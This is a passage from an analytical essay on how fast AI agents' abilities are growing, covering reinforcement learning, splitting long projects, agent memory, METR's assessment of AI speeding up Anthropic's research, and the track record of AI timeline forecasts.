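Neither theory explains why horizons began to grow faster around 2024. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of two-hour programming task once in 20 attempts. The developer runs 1,000 attempts, automatic tests pick out the 50 or so successes, and training makes the choices in those runs more likely. Once the model succeeds half the time, it also begins to solve a few four-hour tasks that it used to fail every time, and it can learn from those successes too. The process needs no human graders, so a developer can repeat it as often as its computing power allows.

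Developers could also expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it started with almost no compute. Suppose a company's total training compute grows fivefold a year, and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% to 50% over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 50-fold in the first year and 25-fold in the second. In the third year it can grow at most tenfold, even if the company gives up all other training, and after that only fivefold a year. This slowdown is a bigger problem for longer tasks because, as Epoch notes, reinforcement learning needs proportionally more attempts as feedback takes longer.

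By this argument, the rapid growth since 2024 is partly a one-time gain, which some companies may have used up early. A comment in *tdko's Shortform* says that xAI had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok. But METR's horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. Other companies may have started with a smaller share of their compute in reinforcement learning, and better practice tasks or AI's help with research may have made up for slower growth in compute. No company can spend more than its whole budget on one kind of training, but the record so far doesn't show when that limit will start to matter.

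People disagree more about whether the skill carries over to work that a program can't check, such as choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

Developers can partly replace the missing check with human judgement. In the 2020 report, Cotra pointed out that recognising good work may be much easier to learn than producing it. Developers could then use a modest number of human ratings to train a model that grades far more attempts. This works only as well as the raters can foresee results. An experienced shopkeeper can tell that selling tungsten cubes below cost is a mistake, but may have no idea whether a second branch will be profitable.

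Agents would improve as fast on messy work as on checkable tasks if their skill at checkable tasks carried over completely, and would hardly improve on messy work if none of it did. The evidence is somewhere in between. Scores on human-graded office tasks have risen quickly, and OpenAI's success rates on delegated research work improved only somewhat more slowly than METR's time horizons. But the people who graded or delegated that work usually knew what a good result looked like.

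Agents do worse when they have to meet the standard of an actual job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. This is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't carry over fully to real work, though a single round of tests can't show how fast the gap is closing. Progress will most likely be fast where people can quickly recognise good work, and much slower where even experts have to wait for the outcome.

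### Splitting a long project into pieces

Cotra suggested in March 2026 that agents may not need to master year-long tasks if most such tasks are bundles of shorter ones. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is easier to divide, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long software project often benefits from a design document and a list of separate jobs, and people nearly always divide up work that takes years.

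If this is true of most long projects, agents that can consistently do about 80 hours of work could keep a project of any size going almost indefinitely. Some agents would spend their 80 hours planning and assigning work, others would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project. The theory therefore predicts a threshold beyond which longer time horizons matter little.

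The threshold looks close. From 27 hours, 80 hours is 1.6 doublings away, or less than six months at METR's current pace. But that is the date for succeeding half the time, and "consistently" is a much higher standard. A 2,000-hour project contains 25 pieces of 80 hours:

| Success on each piece | Chance that all 25 succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 34 million |
| 80% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 78% |

Checking each piece helps a lot. If checks catch every failure and agents get three independent attempts at each piece, an 80% success rate per attempt becomes 99.2% per piece and 82% for the whole project. But Nguyen and Fithian found that real attempts are far from independent, so retries help less than this. And if nobody can check a piece until the project is finished, splitting the project doesn't solve the problem of slow feedback.

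Cotra doubts that the idea will fully work, for a different reason. Even when a project has very thorough planning documents, it helps a lot if everyone has a sense of the bigger picture beyond what the documents capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that people without that sense could carry it out might take two months. That is about 330 hours of work, four times what an 80-hour agent can do. The planning may also be the hardest part to divide.

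Cotra still thinks the approach could work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they can do far more documentation and task-tracking than a human team would tolerate. When agents wrote a C compiler, a precise specification supplied much of the plan. There is no such specification for opening a second shop, and the first shop's results may change what the second should sell.

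Failures in teams of AI agents seem to come mainly from errors by individual agents rather than from handing over work. Wang and colleagues traced 71 of 95 failures to what an agent believed, planned or remembered, and only 11 to messages, delegation and other coordination between agents. Most of those runs were short, so coordination may well cause more trouble in a project that lasts months.

### Memory and learning on the job

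Agents need all this record-keeping because a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, whereas people learn from experience without trying. If an agent discovers that a supplier always delivers late, that knowledge exists only in its prompt or in a file. After six months, the agent may have excellent notes but the same underlying skills it started with.

Many sceptics think the main reason agency won't scale as language did is that ordinary training needs vastly more experience than people need to learn a new skill. Cotra's 2020 report gave a version of this argument. A model that could replace people in many jobs would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as they do, so developers would probably have to train a model that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution took many generations to produce such an ability in animals, and a generation lasts months or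 years. This was Cotra's main reason for thinking that the effective horizon might be very long.

Language models learn within a prompt. GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from a few examples, though Cotra noted that these were mostly things a person would know how to do from the description alone, in under a minute. Agents in 2026 can read an unfamiliar software project and make sensible changes to it, which goes well beyond that. It is still unclear whether such learning can build up over months.

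METR's small comparison of contractors and maintainers showed that lasting familiarity with a project helps a lot. An agent that has to relearn the project each time it starts work loses much of that advantage, although it reads far faster than a contractor.

Models don't use long prompts perfectly, which limits the obvious remedy of putting more of the past into the prompt. In Zhao's experiments, accuracy dropped on the longer version of the task, and the largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the model had to look things up in. For one of the two models, the longer lists added only 144 tokens, about a paragraph of text. Both were open models tested on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not apply to the best agents, but the results suggest that keeping more information can make easy steps harder.

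Saved notes can also preserve mistakes. As Wang and colleagues point out, a computer can easily verify that nobody has altered a stored note, but not that the note was true. They recommend recording where each fact came from and rechecking it against the outside world. An agent could recheck a delivery date by asking the supplier, but it has no easy way to recheck a conclusion about what customers want.

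Developers could instead keep training the model as it works. The usual danger is that new training damages old skills. In 2025, researchers at MIT found that reinforcement learning causes less of this damage than training on worked examples, for the same gain on the new task. But reinforcement learning requires feedback on how well each attempt worked, and a shop may get clear feedback only a few times a year.

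That objection is weaker for a company with many agents, because it can pool their experience. A thousand AI-run shops produce a thousand years of experience in one year, and the developer can use it to train the next model. This could teach agents how to run shops in general without any single agent learning on the job. Each agent would still have to learn about its own suppliers, staff and customers, and would depend on its notes to do so.

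## How far AI is speeding up AI research

For most of the time since 2012, people did nearly all the research behind neural networks. They thought of the improvements, wrote the code, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. If agents take over much of that work, the past pace of progress could be a poor guide to the next few years.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them and analysing the results. Automated researchers could work around the clock, in as many copies as computing power allows. They could also directly improve the next model, which would then be a better researcher, whereas a better shopkeeping agent does little to improve the next model.

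### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks from mid-August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models.

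The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a speed-up, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

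METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Almost all of the earlier period came after the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so progress wasn't slow then.

Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Based on all its evidence, including some it couldn't publish, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

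METR's time horizons offer less support for a doubled pace of progress. In November they were doubling every 3.6 months, only slightly faster than the four months that 80,000 Hours gives for the period since 2024. If the pace had doubled, they would be doubling about every two months. But the horizons cover public models from several companies, so they might not reflect a recent speed-up inside one company.

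METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so the speed-up so far comes from people working with agents.

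### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more compute.

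In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the document was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold.

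On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the document assessed a single model while the announcement was about the company's direction. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of what agents have already done than it sounds.

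### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, argues in three steps that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

1. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to provide all of the acceleration. Let *c* be the yearly growth in training compute and *s* the yearly growth in efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale. For overall progress to become *m* times as fast, efficiency must grow *r* times as fast, where *r* = *m* + (*m* − 1) × *c*/*s*. When the two sources contribute equally, doubling overall progress requires *r* = 3. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.
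2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must rise by *r*², which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. To hold a faster pace without buying compute any faster, the uplift from AI has to keep growing. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the uplift needed today may be about 10.

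Cotra compares a tenfold labour uplift to giving everyone at Anthropic ten days for each day that passes outside the company. This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way. Hiring more people, however many, probably wouldn't have had the same effect.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. The following table uses the fivefold yearly growth in compute and Ho's best guess of tenfold growth in efficiency, so *c*/*s* is about 0.7. It leaves out the third step.

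| Overall pace | Growth in efficiency | Labour uplift if labour counts for 70% | If it counts for 50% | If it counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 2× | 2.7× | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| 3× | 4.4× | 8 | 19 | 139 |

Even if Cotra is right about the importance of labour, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 therefore translates into a required labour uplift of about 2 to 19. That uplift would be half as large if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied. Cotra's tenfold figure is a reasonable central guess, but it comes from assumptions about how research works rather than direct measurement.

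### What the researchers report

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to 10. The match means less than it might because such reports are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People also find it hard to give calibrated answers, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers had shown.

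Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a spring survey, and asks Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic also recorded its programmers contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but its *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

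AI could make researchers 12 times as fast only if the work it has not sped up used to take less than a twelfth of their time. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. If that work had taken 26% of people's time and now took none, they would be only 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the speedup would have to come from large time savings on work that people still lead, including choosing what to study.

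METR's estimate could be right even if the staff are overestimating their uplift threefold. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a true uplift of 4 would still make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is well within METR's range.

### A faster trend or a single jump

Part of the acceleration may be a one-off gain. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, its previous largest. Moving to a larger family can raise scores once without making later progress faster. At the old rate of roughly 15 points a year, a one-time 10-point jump would bring that year's gain to 25 points, making progress look 1.7 times as fast.

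dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways to test this. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data well. Some of the internal models may be early versions of public ones, in which case the chart has fewer independent points than it seems to. There is also a problem of timing. An agent has to be in use for a while before its help shows up in a finished model, so Mythos can't have caused an acceleration that began before anyone had it. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

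A jump alone probably can't explain the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the rate afterwards, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI in a self-reinforcing loop.) METR's finding about training compute also counts against the idea that Anthropic simply spent more, though dprkay isn't sure whether it covers the jump as well as the later slope.

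Hiring is another possible cause. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, one named it as the biggest factor and another put it among the top two. Anthropic's best models also now score so highly on many of the benchmarks that there is little room left to measure improvement.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation is a non-AI factor whose name Anthropic redacted.

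METR's judgement still deserves considerable weight, because METR had better access than any other outside group and published ranges wide enough to include a modest speed-up. The 80% attribution to AI is less certain than the acceleration, because almost nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine the reasons for it. Both findings also concern a single company.

### When a speed-up compounds and when it fades

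If AI has already doubled the pace of AI research, better models might double it again. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on current trends, though he also calls this a naive extrapolation. Whether the extrapolation holds depends on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly AI gets better at it.

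Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research effort as the one before, where effort combines labour and experiment compute. If each doubling also produces models that multiply the available effort by 1.6, each doubling takes 0.875 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the tenth takes about five weeks. If the new models multiply effort by only 1.2, the tenth takes 16 months. Nobody knows the real values well, and fairly small differences in them determine whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down.

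The need for compute to run experiments makes compounding harder. If that compute stays fixed and counts for half, multiplying total effort by 1.4 takes about twice as much labour. An uplift of 10 today would have to exceed 8,000 after ten doublings to keep the pace steady. Companies are buying more chips, which lowers that requirement, but the agents that supply the extra labour also run on chips. This formula may still understate the difficulty, because it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If a team needs a two-week training run to find out whether an idea works, agents that write code faster don't shorten the run.

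Money could become a limit too. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the company's heaviest users of agents reached $7,500 a day per researcher in August, double the figure five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, spending can't keep doubling every five weeks for long.

The remaining constraint is judgement, which becomes a larger share of the work as agents take over the coding. But some research judgements can be checked against results. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. Developers can train models to make such predictions because testing both ideas shows which one does better. They have much less to train on for deciding which problems matter.

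*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration for at least the next year. Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. Some further acceleration therefore seems more likely than not, but reaching superintelligence within a year requires uplift to keep growing despite all of these constraints at once.

### From faster research to open-ended work

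AECI mostly measures performance on well-specified tasks, and METR considers its link to broader ability in the world uncertain. Even if scores on the index rise twice as fast, agents' ability to run a shop may not be improving twice as fast.

Some of the benefit should still spread to messy work, because general improvements in models have made them better at it and researchers with more time can work directly on weaknesses such as memory. Faster research could also make agents capable of long tasks much sooner. On OpenAI's delegated tasks, agents' 50% horizon was about 2.2 hours in October and doubling every five months. At that pace, it would reach a working year in about four years, or in about two if faster research doubled the pace.

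But some of the necessary experiments can't be hurried. If a new way of training shopkeeping agents needs a three-month trial with real customers, developers can try at most four successive versions a year, even if they do everything else ten times faster. Running many shops at once would produce more data from each trial but wouldn't shorten it, and simulated customers may not behave like real ones. Progress on open-ended skills that depend on slow feedback from the world will therefore probably speed up less than progress in mathematics and code.

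Research is partly open-ended, so the question of how far AI can speed it up is more closely connected to the question of how fast agents could advance toward open-ended action than the benchmarks suggest. An AI system that could run a whole research programme would have to choose its own problems, work from incomplete instructions and abandon projects that weren't working. It would already have much of the ability that today's agents lack, although it would have learned those skills in a field where most experiments give an answer within days or weeks.

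## Forecasts, surveys and their track record

Forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. None of these events is quite the same as open-ended action. An AI that can do every human task could certainly run a shop, but one that can replace a company's programmers might still be very bad at it.

### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from the 1,714 answers was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance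 by 2047.

The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then moved by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. Individual answers varied widely.

"Every task" includes physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, and the machines must also cost less than people. Open-ended action on a computer should come earlier, so 2047 is better read as a late bound on when these researchers expect it than as their estimate.

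The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 in April and May 2026. The institute defines AGI as an AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs. This looks easier to achieve than AI Impacts' event, yet the panel's date is three years later, even though it answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The panel includes different people, which may explain the later date. Even this AGI might not be capable of open-ended action, because the 10% of tasks it can't do could be the vague, slow ones.

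People who bet on when AGI will arrive expect it sooner than the experts surveyed do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found in April that prediction markets, like forecasts based on computing power, put their central estimates in the 2030s. Their definitions of AGI vary, which may explain some of the difference from the expert surveys.

Expert forecasts seem to respond only weakly to developments in AI. In surveys from 2012 and 2013, experts already gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, the same range as recent medians. Perhaps those experts were right, but people may also tend to answer "a few decades" whatever the evidence. Individuals do change their minds a good deal, though. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed people from the 2016 survey in 2019, the year before GPT-3 came out, and found that their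 combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

### How the wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues asked a separate group when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. The 774 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for all tasks. This gap makes little sense if an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

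Nobody knows the reason for the gap. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated dates for four particular jobs, then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have led them to imagine a whole job, with its responsibility and odd situations. If so, the later date partly reflects doubts about open-ended work that a question about "tasks" doesn't raise.

An even smaller change in wording also has a large effect. Half of the researchers gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers put that year 17 years away. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The published forecast of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Turning a few answers from each person into one curve also requires several judgement calls,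 as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

Readers can misunderstand a well-worded question too. LEAP members predicted what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected its report after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that nobody had given a probability. A panellist could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and therefore see no chance that most of them will.

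Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee notes that the report doesn't explain what would count as AGI, though it does grade its old predictions, and rated two of the previous year's right, five partly right and three wrong.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

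The AI Futures Project publishes more precise definitions and revises its dates every few months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, all during 2027.

That was the year they thought most likely, but their medians were later, because a long tail of late dates puts a forecast's median well after its most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff had already slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Others on the team had medians from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, and the post suggested thinking of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

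The project's later forecasts mostly concern the arrival of two kinds of AI. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is harder to achieve and closer to open-ended action, since researchers have to decide what to study.

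| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Takeoff (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

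The later dates forecast in December 2025 came with a new numerical model and a lower estimate of how much AI was helping research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put AI's boost to research at the end of 2025 at about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

About three months later, at the start of April, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including METR's revised task suite and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

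A simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes shows the size of each change. Reaching three working years takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old rate and 49 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year shortens the time at the new rate to 43 months. About a quarter of the total 25-month reduction therefore comes from a new guess about how good an automated coder has to be. The project's own dates were earlier than these because its model allows for accelerating growth.

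### Forecasting from coding speed

In August the project itself called this a huge weakness, since nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of setting the date. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers:

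*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *u*₀ is the uplift today and *d* is the number of months in which the gain, *u* − 1, doubles. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings or 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

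| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (upper figure from METR's second trial with programmers) | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's guess) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 (average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff) | September 2027 | May 2027 |

So large disagreements about how much AI helps now change the date by less than two years. But the formula assumes that the gain keeps doubling until coding is automated, which is the hardest part to know. If agents soon run into work they can't do, such as deciding what to build, the uplift could level off at 5.

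Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from the time horizons, the revenue and the uplift. He chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

Kokotajlo put 80% of his probability between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland between June 2027 and October 2070. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

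From August on, all the forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible, so a government pause that delayed everything to 2035 would not make them wrong. Earlier forecasts hadn't been clear about this assumption, so some of the change in dates may come from a change in the question.

### The November update

Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually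 all cognitive tasks before 2028. Such an AI could take open-ended action, at least on a computer.

The project used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. The project's main model gives February 2027 when it keeps only the simulated histories in which AI's speed-up matches the 1.7 figure.

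Discarding those histories is risky, because when a model gives an observation a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were only 1.3, in which case nearly all the histories that were kept are too fast. Several of the other methods also rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn of possible errors. They couldn't determine why their model had been wrong.

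In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the dates moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that people who had listened to Anthropic and OpenAI should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

A good forecaster changes the date when new evidence arrives, and can't know beforehand in which direction. The 2027 date also falls within the range Lifland gave in August. But his median for automating coding moved two years later and then two years earlier within sixteen months, and in November he expected a harder event about two years sooner still. One more report could easily move these dates by another two years, so they are too unstable for anyone to plan around a particular year.

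### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages: inventing a method, building useful products, people first using those products, and reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

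The essay also gives a reason to expect agents' abilities to grow slowly. Developers can't foresee everything that will go wrong in real use, so even with a better model they have to release a product, see how it fails and improve it, as they did with self-driving cars. Where failures are dangerous, they have to do this carefully.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and think it's hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. They were planning a book on the subject for 2027. Kapoor was not surprised by METR's November 2026 results on open-ended tasks, which suggests that he still holds this view.

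Their case is strong for shops, hospitals and banks, which have customers to protect and habits to change. It is weaker for AI companies, where researchers began using agents within months and could start using a new one the day it was ready. An AI company could therefore have a system capable of open-ended research long before an ordinary business trusted one to handle its lease. Such a system might also help speed up some of the later stages.

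Karpathy's ten-year estimate for an agent that could replace an employee lies between these views, at about 2035.

### How forecasts of ability have turned out

Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) assessed eighteen months of these forecasts in October, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

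| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most people's, so the typical error was even larger. He blames himself partly for not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast one continued.

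The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The result gives some reason to doubt similar predictions of a large gap between checkable work and open-ended work, though a proof is itself work that a computer can check.

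Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on some benchmarks and overestimated it on others. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people around the end of 2024. Among those who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had reached by the end of 2024, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests real software repairs, respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the best model got 81%.

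*AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario by comparing the speed of progress on each measure with the speed they had predicted. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. By August they preferred a range of 70–90%.

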